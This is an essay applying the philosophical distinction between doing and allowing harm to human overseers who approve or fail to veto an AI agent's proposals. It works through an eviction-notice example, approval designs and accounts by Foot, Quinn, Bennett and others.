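# Doing and allowing when a human does not veto an AI's proposal

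## Approval designs and the difference between doing and allowing

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by acting on the world, for example by sending messages, changing records and spending money. The organisations that run them often give a person, the overseer, the power to approve or stop what an agent proposes. Under opt-in approval, an action happens only if the overseer approves it. Under default-proceed, it happens unless the overseer stops it within a period called the veto window. Philosophers have long disputed whether doing harm (bringing it about) differs morally from allowing harm (failing to prevent a harm one could have prevented). Either design can mislead us about which of these an overseer has done, because clicking Approve looks like doing something and staying silent looks like letting it happen.

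Suppose Dana manages a block of flats and an AI agent handles the correspondence. The agent's records show a tenant in arrears, so it proposes to send that tenant an eviction notice at noon. The tenant has paid, but the bank credited the money to the wrong account. Dana does not know about the error, and the notice would harm someone who owes nothing. Under opt-in approval, the agent sends the notice only if Dana clicks Approve, whereas under default-proceed it sends the notice at noon unless Dana clicks Stop.

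The case has five versions:

- Approved: Dana reads the proposal and clicks Approve.
- Welcomed: Dana reads it and leaves it alone, because Dana wants the notice sent.
- Tolerated: Dana reads it and leaves it alone, but would not mind if someone else stopped it.
- Missed: Dana never opens the message.
- Blocked: the Stop button does not work, so the notice goes whether or not Dana presses it.

Approved uses opt-in approval, and the other four cases use default-proceed. The tenant gets the same letter in all five cases. Dana's visible behavior is the same in Welcomed and Tolerated, which differ only in what Dana wants. This contrast comes from Warren Quinn's 1989 example of a train passenger who could stop the train and chooses not to.

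Missed is a lapse, an occasion when the overseer does not consider the proposal at all. Lapses also happen under opt-in approval, but there the letter is not sent if the overseer never opens the message. This is the main difference in how the two designs work, and it does not always favour opt-in approval. If the agent had proposed an urgent gas repair, a lapse under opt-in approval would have been the harmful one, because it would have delayed the repair. Opt-in approval can also fail through reflex approval, where the overseer clicks Approve without considering the proposal, which looks exactly like Approved from the outside.

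### Levels, loops and consent

Both designs are much older than AI agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, from full human control to a computer that acts entirely by itself. People now mostly quote the scale in a shortened wording from 2000, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints. Its upper levels are roughly as follows:

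| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human |

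Opt-in approval is level 5 and default-proceed is level 6. The design in Blocked is nominally level 6, but it works more like level 7 because the agent acts and Dana only hears about it.

Critics of the scale proposed splitting automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In this scheme, the two designs differ only at the last stage. Under either design, the agent has already retrieved the rent records, counted the tenant as a debtor and chosen eviction over a reminder letter before Dana sees anything. Those earlier steps matter for whose decision the eviction is.

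Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the step from 5 to 6 on the 10-point scale, from an approval requirement to a veto window, is a change of kind and not just of degree. Under an approval requirement, the process produces no output without the person's contribution. Under a veto window, it produces its output by default, and the person can only divert it. They use this distinction to clarify two terms that engineers and lawyers use loosely. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot finish without them, and "on the loop" if it runs without them but they can step in. The older *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives similar definitions, in which an in-the-loop system cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation, an on-the-loop system can mostly manage alone under normal conditions, and an out-of-the-loop system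 acts alone under all conditions, including when errors occur.

The gate and the switch seem to capture the structure better than the spatial metaphor does, but they have an awkward consequence for Blocked. A person is on the loop only if they can change the outcome. Dana's button does not work, so Dana is not on the loop, regardless of the job description.

Baum and Laux also discuss the person who watches and deliberately does not intervene, as Dana does in Welcomed and Tolerated. They hold that such watching makes no causal difference to the particular output, but still serves a purpose because the watcher would have caught a bad output. They are right about the causal difference if one compares what happened with what would have happened had Dana been asleep, since the notice goes out at noon either way. But if the comparison is with Dana clicking Stop, Dana's silence determines whether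 the notice goes out. Much of the philosophical argument about silence is over which comparison to make.

Aviation researchers draw much the same contrast between management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under management by exception, it can start actions on its own, and the pilot steps in when something looks wrong. *Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred consent and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference moved toward exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. But requiring consent does not guarantee scrutiny, and pilots in the flight scenarios of *Management by consent in human-machine systems* often missed conflicts in what the automation proposed. Olson (2001) reported in *Identifying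 and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that as automation took over direct control of aircraft, wrong control actions became rarer and failures to step in became more common.

### The two designs in current products

Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents, is a clear example of opt-in approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of it. In the first, the user confirms the proposed action. In the second, control returns to the user, who can change the details before anything happens. With the second form, Dana could turn the eviction notice into a reminder.

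Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can operate as a default-proceed design. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe its five permission tiers, which run from a default that prompts the user before anything dangerous to a setting that removes the approval gates altogether. A user who removes the gates and watches the screen can still interrupt. The veto window then has no fixed length and lasts as long as the agent takes over each step. According to Anthropic's own measurements, which Bengio and colleagues cite, experienced users approve automatically more often than others do and also interrupt more often. So at least some people who give up approving steps in advance still interrupt the agent.

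OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf, had what OpenAI called a "watch mode", which fits neither design neatly. On sensitive sites such as email, the user had to be present and actively supervise the agent but did not have to approve each step. This rule is meant to make Missed impossible while leaving Welcomed and Tolerated possible.

In practice a single agent often mixes the designs. Huang and Zhou describe a pattern in which fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a human reviews the rest. The designer sorts actions by how easily someone could undo them and how much damage they could do. In one of their cases, an agent for telephone networks has five minutes to handle each alert. It repairs low-priority faults by itself and has to pass high-priority ones to a person. Designers let some actions through without review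 because agents now take such long chains of actions that, according to Bengio and colleagues, nobody could approve each one, and because frequent prompts teach people to click without reading. An eviction notice is high-stakes and hard to take back once the tenant has read it, so most schemes of this type would send it to Dana for approval, though a landlord with thousands of flats could choose to let such notices go out without it.

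An undo button differs from a veto window because it lets a person reverse an action only after it has taken effect. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), one version of the test system recorded, without asking for confirmation, that a patient had taken a medicine, then showed an option to reverse the entry. Baum and Laux make the same distinction, based on whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect. If Dana could recall the notice at five past twelve, that might spare the tenant a good deal of trouble, but the veto window would still have closed at noon.

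### Three distinctions that people run together

Whether Dana made a relevant movement, whether Dana did or allowed the harm, and whether Dana intended it are separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* uses a handful of small cases to distinguish them. They are easy to confuse because a click suggests doing harm and intending it, while silence suggests allowing harm without intending it.

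Philippa Foot held in 1978 that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance will generally spoil it, and not merely allow something else to spoil it. If she is right, a person can do harm through inaction. Jonathan Bennett gave the reverse case in 1981. A donor phones an attorney to cancel a regular payment, and a child who would have lived on the money starves. The natural description is that the donor let the child die, even though the donor Bennett describes allowed the harm by acting.

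Both cases are open to dispute. A philosopher who holds that nobody can do anything by doing nothing will want to redescribe Foot's actor, perhaps as someone who broke a promise and left the theatre to suffer the result. But the two cases are enough to show that we can't infer whether Dana did harm or allowed it just from whether Dana acted. The click in Approved is certainly an action, but it might resemble the donor's phone call more than a shove. That would make it a case of enabling, which means removing something that would have stopped a harmful sequence. Dana's silence in Welcomed is certainly inaction, but it might resemble the actor's failure to appear on stage.

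Intention is independent of both of the other distinctions. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has killed that person unintentionally. Someone who watches a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune has allowed a death and intended it. Dana intends the notice to go out in Welcomed, and presumably in Approved too, but does not intend in any version for a tenant who owes nothing to receive it.

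Someone who thinks Dana behaves worse in Approved than in Tolerated may be reacting to the click or to what Dana wants, because the versions differ in both. Comparing Approved with Welcomed shows the effect of the click, since Dana's wish is roughly the same in each. Dana makes no movement in either Welcomed or Tolerated, so comparing those two shows the effect of the wish.

Ease of prevention can also be confused with the difference between doing and allowing. Refraining from killing is usually easier than rescuing, and this alone may explain some of the leniency people show toward those who allow harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is only a tendency, since throwing a life preserver is easy and holding back against an attacker may be hard. Dana's choice does not follow the tendency, because clicking Stop takes no more effort than clicking Approve. In Welcomed and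 Tolerated, Dana therefore cannot plead that preventing the harm would have been too demanding.

It would also be a mistake to build the moral verdict into the definition and count Dana as having done the harm because Dana behaved badly. That would settle by definition whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, and it would get obvious cases wrong. Parents who do not feed their children behave appallingly but allow harm rather than do it, and a person who kills in self-defence does harm but may have done nothing wrong.

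Philosophers disagree about how much the distinction matters morally. James Rachels argued in 1975 that it makes no moral difference in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who had planned to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith. Quinn replied that the distinction concerns justification, not blame. On his view, doing harm requires a stronger justification than allowing it, but the two can be equally bad when there is no good reason for either.

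Quinn's reply seems more useful for approval prompts. On this reply, "Dana only allowed it" might show that Dana needed weaker grounds for letting the notice go than for sending it, and so perhaps had less of a duty to check the arrears first, but it would not show that Dana is free of blame. This difference is worrying if a company can produce it by relabelling a button.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility, and authorship

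Disputes about overseers often stall because one person means "responsible" causally and another means it morally or legally. Causal responsibility concerns whether Dana's behaviour helps to explain why the tenant got the notice. In a wide sense it does in Approved, Welcomed, Tolerated and Missed, because in each case Dana could have acted in a way that would have kept the notice from being sent. In Blocked, nothing Dana does with the button would change the outcome. Some philosophers prefer a narrower sense of "cause" that covers only doing and not allowing, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has made clear exactly what that sense is.

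Moral responsibility concerns whether Dana merits praise or blame. It arguably requires some kind of causal responsibility, but the wide kind is enough. For example, people rightly blame a neighbour who promised to water the houseplants and let them die. Bennett thought only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" sound like "I had nothing to do with it". Dana could easily fall into that muddle in Tolerated and feel like a bystander, because the notice would have gone out even if Dana had not been there.

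Legal responsibility depends on rules and roles, and it can fall on someone who was not present, such as the landlord who employs Dana. It can also depend on how the approval process is designed. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish mere human monitoring, a single human action at the end of the process, and extended back-and-forth between person and machine. They argue that legal status and safety vary greatly between these arrangements, and they warn against "scapegoating", in which a human takes the blame for failures outside their control. Dana's click in Approved is a single action at the end, and it puts a name on the file, which makes Dana easy to blame.

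Baum and Laux find a similar gap in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", but on its wording alone, a company could comply by having a person approve every output without review. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Well-prepared people who can stop a system may therefore protect the public better than a bored person who must approve each decision. This argument shows that a good version of one design can beat a bad version of the other, but not which design is better when companies build both with equal care.

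A person is the author of a decision when it expresses their own judgement. An official who signs a thousand forms unread can cause what follows, deserve blame for it and be held liable by a court, without being the author of any of the thousand decisions. Causal position does not settle authorship because, as Baum and Laux observe, two people in identical causal roles may differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the system or through it. Their test is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. Dana could have done so by looking at the bank statements. But a manager who has spent two years seeing tenants only as the agent's risk scores may have lost the habit of judging them in any other way, and reading the proposal carefully will not fully restore it.

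Whether Dana did or allowed the harm to the tenant is a separate question from whether the decision to send the notice was Dana's own. A manager who clicks Approve on forty proposals in a morning without reading them has plainly acted, and may well have done harm, but those decisions express hardly any of the manager's own judgement. In Welcomed, Dana never touches the keyboard and may only have allowed the harm, but Dana read the proposal, thought about it and wanted the tenant to get the letter.

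## Does silence bring the outcome about or allow it?

In Tolerated, Dana reads the proposal at half past eleven, leaves it alone and goes back to the post. The agent sends the notice at noon. Most people would say that Dana let the notice go out in Tolerated but sent it in Approved. Philosophers have tried to explain this difference by looking at the chain of events that ends in harm, by asking what would have happened without the person, and by comparing what the person did with everything else they could have done. These approaches mostly agree about Tolerated, but much less about Approved or about whether the difference matters morally.

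### Harmful sequences

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, distinguished two main kinds of allowing. One is forbearing to prevent, which requires a sequence of events already under way that the person could stop, as when someone could turn off a leaking tap but leaves it running. The other is enabling, such as pulling out a plug so that the water flows. She contrasted these with two ways of doing harm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as initiating a harmful sequence and sustaining one that would otherwise have stopped.

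By half past eleven in Tolerated, the agent has picked out the tenant, written the notice and scheduled it, so a sequence is under way. The Stop button works, so Dana could break the sequence but doesn't. Dana has therefore allowed the harm by forbearing to prevent it. In Blocked, Dana has not even allowed the harm in this sense, because Foot requires that the person be able to intervene.

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot says that a person merely allows a sequence that their own agency did not start. If Dana had set the agent to look for arrears, this verdict might not apply.

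The meaning of "under way" is also less clear than it looks. Quinn imagined a man who usually refuels an elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out, but one day rushes off to save some friends instead. He allows the neighbour to die, yet it seems odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before he left. In response, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of these analyses, drops the condition about timing and requires only that the sequence be "appropriately independent" of the person's behaviour. This can't mean causal independence, since a person doesn't allow a sequence that would have unfolded identically whatever they did. Nobody can apply the requirement with confidence until someone explains what "appropriately independent" does mean.

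The eviction agent checks for a veto at noon, finds none and sends the notice. Dana's silence is therefore an input to the program, much as a click would be, whereas a boulder rolls downhill without any check on whether a passer-by objects. This difference might suggest that the sequence depends on Dana too closely for Dana merely to have allowed it, but the philosopher Fiona Woollard's version of Foot's account offers a reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard holds that some facts, such as a push, are suited to be part of a sequence, while others are normally only conditions for it. The absence of a click looks like a mere condition, and the program's check for a click doesn't seem to change that.

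Silence can sometimes start a sequence, though. *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008) treats Foot's absent actor as someone who starts, by omission, a very short sequence that ends in a spoiled performance. An approval system could have the same structure. Suppose Dana had to confirm each month that the rent had arrived, and the agent began an eviction in the first month without a confirmation. If Dana forgot, Dana would look rather like the actor, but also like the man with the furnace, who only allowed a death. The four relations alone don't explain why the actor and the man differ.

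Foot's scheme does not clearly classify Approved as doing or allowing. She set aside allowing in the sense of giving permission, because it involves authority, and clicking Approve is naturally described as giving permission. If we apply her four relations anyway, the click might be enabling, since it lifts the hold on a notice the agent has already prepared. It might equally be sustaining, since the notice would have gone no further without it. Enabling counts as allowing and sustaining counts as doing, but Woollard complains, among other objections, that Foot never explains how to tell them apart.

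The classification matters to Foot because it affects what a person may do. In one of her cases, rescuers racing to save five people from the tide leave someone else to die. In another, they can reach the five only by driving over a person trapped on the road. She thinks they may go on in the first case but not in the second, because people have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be helped. Suppose that at a minute to noon Dana has time to stop either the tenant's notice or a batch of five equally mistaken ones. On Foot's view, Dana may let the single notice go out in order to stop the five. But suppose the single mistaken notice needs approval, and approving it is the only way to keep the agent too busy to send the five. Whether Dana may click then depends heavily on whether the click does harm or only enables it.

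### What would have happened with Dana asleep

Another test is what would have happened without Dana. Suppose Dana had been asleep at the desk from eleven until one. Under default-proceed, the notice would still have gone out at noon, so by this test Dana allowed the harm. Under opt-in approval, nobody would have clicked to approve the notice and it would have stayed a draft, so Dana did the harm.

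The test sorts the two designs neatly because applying it amounts to looking up the default, which is the outcome the designer set for when the overseer does nothing. This is some reason to doubt the test as an account of what Dana did.

The answer also depends on how we imagine Dana's absence. Shelly Kagan considered a version of the test based on what would have happened if the person had never existed, and gave a counterexample. A king's youngest son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now king, for food. The brother refuses, and the younger man starves. The new king clearly allows this death. But if he had never existed, the younger brother would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat, so by this test the king killed him. Similarly, if Dana had never existed, the landlord might have hired someone who phones the bank before every eviction, but it would be strange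 if that made Dana's silence in Tolerated a case of doing harm.

Asking instead what would have happened if the person had been absent gives the wrong answer when someone else would have done the same thing. In Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample, an SS officer, Franz, tortures a prisoner to death. Had Franz stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. By this test, Franz only allowed the death, which is absurd. The same problem arises with opt-in approval if requests pass to a deputy when Dana is away and the deputy approves everything. When Dana clicks Approve, the click counts as only allowing the notice to go out, because it would have gone out anyway. By appointing one such deputy, a company could make all its approvers count as only allowing what they approve.

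The absence test can also mislead in the other direction, by counting allowing as doing. In *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett imagines a car that rolls off a cliff past a bystander who could have stopped it. A fool set it rolling only because he saw the bystander there, so the bystander's absence would have saved the car. Similarly, an agent might make proposals only when a manager is logged in. If Dana had been away, there would have been no notice, so the absence test would count Dana's silence as doing harm.

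The sleeping version avoids this problem, because Dana is still logged in. Bennett developed it from the work of Alan Donagan, who distinguished intervening in the course of nature from abstaining. On Bennett's reading, a person allows something if they could have prevented it and it would still have happened had they not exercised their agency at all. This version still gives odd results when bodies move involuntarily. Suppose Dana's finger is over the Stop button and about to twitch, and Dana holds it still. Had Dana not exercised any agency, the finger would have twitched and stopped the notice, so Dana counts as having made the notice go out by holding still.

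Asking only what would have happened if Dana had reacted differently doesn't separate doing from allowing. If Dana had not left the notice alone, Dana would have stopped it, so Tolerated becomes a case of doing harm. As Kagan pointed out, the same reasoning turns every other case of allowing harm into a case of doing harm, so the distinction disappears.

### Counting the ways Dana could have moved

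Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, asked whether a thing happened because of something the person did or something the person did not do. He wanted a distinction that didn't rely on verbs such as "kill" and "let", because people often make a moral judgement before they choose the verb. Whether we say someone "killed" a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whose job it was to water it. "Let" also fits Missed badly, since we don't normally say that people let something happen when they had no idea it was coming.

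At the last moment when clicking Stop would still work, Dana could move in many ways, including not moving at all. Some of these ways lead to the notice going out, and the rest do not. If only a tiny share lead to it, Dana's behaviour is positively relevant to the notice, which is Bennett's counterpart of doing. If nearly all of them do, Dana's behaviour is negatively relevant, which is his counterpart of allowing. If neither group is much larger than the other, his later version gives no verdict.

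Bennett compares the parts by how specific the movements in them are, because each part contains infinitely many possible movements and counting can't show which is larger. Two descriptions of a movement take up equal room if they are equally exact about its speed and direction. A few dozen fairly specific movements of hand and finger would cover the ways of clicking Stop. For each of these, there is an equally specific movement in which the pointer lands just beside the button and the notice goes out. These near misses take up as much room as the successful clicks, yet they are a minute fraction of the movements that let the notice go out, which also include drinking tea, sorting keys and walking out of the room. N is therefore almost all of M, and Dana's silence in Tolerated is negatively relevant. Under opt-in approval, the same reasoning about the Approve button makes N tiny, so Dana's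 click is positively relevant.

Bennett and Donagan thus classify both ordinary designs the same way. The result of Donagan's test depends on whether N includes the one point at which Dana exercises no agency, while the result of Bennett's depends on how big N is. Bennett thought that people confidently call something allowing only when both tests classify it that way.

Suppose we change the design so that the notice goes out only if nobody touches the mouse for a minute. Dana can keep off the mouse in many ways, such as drinking tea or walking out, so N is still by far the larger part and Dana still allows the harm. Reversing Bennett's verdict takes a much more sensitive timer. Suppose Dana can't leave the office, and a camera cancels the notice if it detects any movement larger than breathing. Nearly everything Dana could do now saves the tenant, so if Dana stays still and the notice goes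 out, Dana is positively relevant to it on Bennett's account.

This is close to a case that Bennett described and Quinn used against him. Henry is in a sealed room full of metallic dust. If he keeps still, the dust will settle, close a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, but any movement will prevent this. Bennett has to count Henry's stillness as doing, while most people think Henry merely allows Bill to die. In Quinn's second case, any movement by Henry triggers the explosion. Bennett then has to count a wave of the arm as allowing, although it seems a plain case of killing. Likewise, if the camera took any movement as approval and Dana reached for a cup, Bennett would have to say that she merely allowed the tenant's eviction.

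Quinn added that our moral reactions also count against Bennett's view. It seems permissible for Henry to stay still in the first case if that is the only way to save five other people, but not to move in the second case to save them.

Bennett stood by his verdict. He argued that people are used to stillness going with allowing, and that they wrongly carry this association over to contrived cases where stillness is almost the only way to produce some result. He also asked readers to imagine Henry straining to keep still because he wants the explosion, which feels much more like making it happen. His other example was a person sitting on someone's chest who will suffocate her by not moving, which does seem to be killing.

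The last example is the strongest, but it may support a different account. The sitter's weight stops the victim breathing, so Foot could say, without counting possible movements, that the sitter sustains the fatal sequence. The example shows that a person can do harm while still, but not that Dana does so in front of the camera, because Dana's body isn't pressing on anyone.

The mouse version raises a separate difficulty, because Bennett's answer depends on what we measure. Dana's silence counted as allowing only because Bennett measures movements of the whole body. If we measured only what Dana could do with the mouse, leaving it untouched would be one of many possibilities, and the same silence would count as doing. If we counted options on the screen, each ordinary design would offer two, clicking the button and not clicking it. The options would split evenly, so Bennett's account would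 give no answer.

Bennett saw this problem and discussed counting the kinds of thing a person could do with some money, rather than the movements involved. He agreed that this felt natural, but he couldn't find a way to list the kinds that didn't already rest on moral judgements, and he later conceded that he might be using the wrong measure. An interface supplies a list of options that doesn't depend on moral judgements, but its designer can make the list as long as they like. Adding six more buttons that all send the notice surely can't change what Dana does by leaving the screen alone.

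Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, gives a more technical objection. In three dimensions, velocities at or below half of one's top speed fill only an eighth of the space of possible velocities, so moving faster than that fills the other seven-eighths and counts as negative. Bennett could reply that his later version requires a much more uneven split. But if we lower the threshold to a tenth of top speed, the faster movements fill 99.9 per cent of the space. If an app sent the notice whenever Dana moved faster than that, triggering it with a brisk wave of the hand would count as allowing.

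The careless deputy is a problem for Bennett too. In another of Howard-Snyder's cases, Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Most of what Sassan could have done would still have left Victor dead, so on Bennett's account Sassan's relevance to the death is negative, even though he fired the bullet. Bennett replied that the relevant outcome is Victor's death by a particular time, which Sassan may have brought forward. But we can change the story so that Baxter's shot would have killed Victor at the same moment. In an office, the timing may already be the same. If all approved notices go out in a batch at noon, this one goes out then whether Dana or the deputy approves it.

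*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* traces these failures to the assumption that a person who does or allows harm must affect whether the harm occurs. That assumption is false, since a person can cause something that a backup would otherwise have caused. The paper suggests applying the counterfactual test to the person's conduct instead of to the harm. If Dana had not existed, Dana would not have clicked Approve, so the click is an action, but it would still be true that Dana did not click Stop, so the silence is an inaction.

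This repair works best alongside Quinn's account, on which a person does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action and allows harm if it is an inaction. Dana's most direct contribution is clicking in Approved, whatever the deputy would have done, and failing to click Stop in Tolerated. Quinn made an exception for people who want what a machine is about to do, which affects Welcomed but not Tolerated. The repaired account seems to handle ordinary approval prompts better than either counterfactual test alone. But it again depends on whether Dana acted, and Foot denied that this settles whether a person did or allowed harm.

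### Whether the choice of default matters morally

Bennett thought it obvious that his distinction had no moral weight. If Dana is to blame for the notice, the blame can't shrink just because most of the other things Dana could have done would have had the same result.

Bennett also described a pair of cases that closely matches the two designs. Ten people each control one switch in a circuit that causes an atrocity if current flows. In the first case, the power is on and all the switches are open, so the atrocity happens only if everyone closes their switch. In the second, all the switches are closed and the power is about to come on, so the atrocity happens unless someone opens one. He held that each of the ten is directly to blame in both cases. He also mentioned a version of the second case with only one switch, where one person's inaction alone makes the difference between no chance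 of the atrocity and certainty. If Dana controls the only switch, the first arrangement is opt-in approval and the second is default-proceed.

Foot defended the distinction that Bennett attacked, but she wouldn't have placed much weight on the default either. She said that a respirator someone had to turn on each morning would raise the same moral problems as the ones already in use. For Foot, the origin of the harmful sequence matters, and a manufacturer can change the default without changing that origin. If the click in Approved only enables the harm, Dana allows the harm under both designs.

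Bennett thought that how burdensome it is to avoid a harm matters, and that this explains much of the appeal of the distinction between doing and allowing. A requirement to do a particular thing leaves few ways to comply, all of which may be burdensome, whereas a requirement not to do it leaves many. He illustrated this with the difference between being banished to Liechtenstein and being banished from it. Under opt-in approval, Dana can avoid ever sending a mistaken notice by not approving anything unchecked, even while on vacation. Under default-proceed, Dana has to check every proposal before its deadline. This difference is large over a year, but it disappears for a single notice that Dana has already read. Someone who accepts Bennett's view could therefore be more lenient toward Dana for missing a deadline in a bad week, but not for reading the notice and ignoring it.

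*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, a companion survey, disputes Bennett's claim that his distinction is obviously morally insignificant. Its argument is that a duty to make one specific movement restricts a person's freedom more than a duty to avoid one, and can amount to putting their body at someone else's use. This seems a fair point about strangers, but it has less force for a manager who is already at the desk with the proposal open.

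Rachels tried to show that the distinction has no weight by comparing Smith, who drowns his cousin, with Jones, who watches the boy drown. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he stated without qualification that letting die is just as bad as killing. Bennett agreed with him but distrusted arguments from such wicked characters, because he thought we can't trust ourselves to notice a small moral difference when both people are behaving so appallingly. Richard Trammell made the same point by observing that two wines may differ even if nobody can tell them apart once both contain green persimmon juice.

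Kagan objects to drawing a conclusion about all pairs from one pair. Rachels needs what Kagan calls the additive assumption, that each morally relevant factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount. On that assumption, if doing harm adds nothing to the badness of Smith's conduct, it adds nothing anywhere. But the factors might combine in some other way, perhaps by multiplying. A higher interest rate makes no difference to someone with an empty account, but we wouldn't conclude that interest rates never matter. Other pairs give the opposite result. Foot's two rescues each end with one person dead and five alive, yet driving over the trapped person seems far worse than leaving someone behind. If the inference were valid, the two pairs together would prove a contradiction. Kagan's objection counts equally against using Foot's pair to show that doing harm is always worse.

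Others deny that Smith and Jones are equal. Scott Hill objected that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, while Smith had no chance merely to let him die. Hill added a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him instead of letting him die, and judged this man worse than both. A default-proceed system could give Dana a similar choice by adding a Send Now button. Pressing it when the notice would go out at noon anyway seems a little worse than leaving it alone, though perhaps only because pressing it suggests that Dana is eager. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill accepts that Rachels's cases and his own produce conflicting intuitions, at least one of which must be mistaken. Each side has an explanation of where the other's intuition goes wrong, so the cases alone can't settle the matter.

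Frances Kamm proposed another way to test for a difference between doing and allowing. Suppose the drowned boy could be brought back to life by killing the man responsible. Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. For an overseer, the equivalent question is who should pay for the tenant's hotel. If we would charge Dana more readily in Approved than in Tolerated, we think the click matters, even if we also think Dana behaved equally badly in both. It isn't clear that we would, since Dana read the same notice in both cases and could have prevented the outcome in either, by not clicking in Approved or by clicking once in Tolerated.

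In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) uses people's rights to support his view that the distinction between doing and allowing concerns justification, not blame. In one of his examples, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have a right that the police not enter their homes without permission, and a similar right against ordinary citizens. The right against the police is easier to override, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. So a right that is easier to override can still be just as serious to violate without justification.

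On Quinn's view, the distinction matters most when Dana has a good excuse. If Dana spends the last half-hour before noon getting people away from a gas leak, that may justify letting a notice go out unchecked. It would hardly justify approving one without reading it, and the leak gives Dana no reason to do so.

The table gives each account's verdict on Approved and Tolerated, assuming that someone else started the agent and that no deputy is waiting.

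| Account | Approved (opt-in approval) | Tolerated (default-proceed) | Does the difference matter morally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot: relation to the sequence | Allowing if the click enables, doing if it initiates or sustains | Allowing | Yes, because claims against harm are stronger than claims to help |
| Donagan: what if Dana had been asleep? | Doing | Allowing | Bennett found no reason to think so |
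| Bennett: share of possible movements | Doing | Allowing | No, though the cost of avoiding the harm does |
| Quinn: most direct contribution | Doing | Allowing | Yes, for what can justify the conduct |

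## Whether clicking Approve only removes a barrier

Donagan's, Bennett's and Quinn's accounts all imply that Dana does harm in Approved, and most people would agree. But there is a simple argument that Dana doesn't. By the time the proposal reaches Dana, the agent has already decided on eviction and written the letter. It would have sent the letter if the software hadn't stopped it at a gate, where proposals wait for approval. On this description, clicking Approve adds nothing to the plan and only removes the last barrier to it. If removing a barrier is a way of allowing harm, as Foot thought, then Dana only allows the harm under either design.

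### Nets, respirators, gallows and accountants

Philosophers test this idea on cases where someone removes a thing that was keeping a victim safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the best-known ones:

- Net: a person jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter sets up a free-standing net below. While the firefighter is busy elsewhere, the jumper's enemy takes the net away and the jumper dies.
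- Respirator: a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it. The doctor disconnects the first patient to save the five.
- Gallows: an innocent man stands on a trap door with a noose around his neck. Someone pulls the lever, the door opens and he hangs.
- Accountant: a client has given an accountant full power of attorney. Through a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away a tenth of the client's income, which would save lives in a remote village. The client phones to stop the payment, and the villagers die.

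The enemy, the hangman, the doctor and the client all actively remove or cancel something that would have kept someone alive. Yet the enemy and the hangman seem to kill, while the doctor and the client seem only to let people die.

The accountant case involves a default-proceed system, since the accountant will pay unless the client objects. If the client objects, the villagers die. If the client only lets them die, then a manager who clicks Stop on an agent's urgent gas repair only allows the leak to hurt someone. A click can therefore allow harm, so we need some further reason to think that clicking Approve does harm rather than allows it.

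Quinn and Bennett treat every removal of a barrier as doing harm, because the harm comes about through something the person did. This gives the expected verdict on Approved, but it also implies that the client's phone call is a killing. Quinn seems to have noticed the problem. According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, he said his account might need "special amendments" for active withdrawals of aid but never explained what they were.

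Rickless (2011), in *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm*, argues the opposite, that enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it. On his definition, enabling harm requires a causal sequence that already exists. He thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement of the net case. If a well-meaning passer-by moved the net from under one jumper to catch five others, Rickless would say she merely allowed the one to die. He treats the gallows differently. Nothing threatened the man until someone pulled the lever, so on his view pulling it starts a harmful sequence and counts as doing harm.

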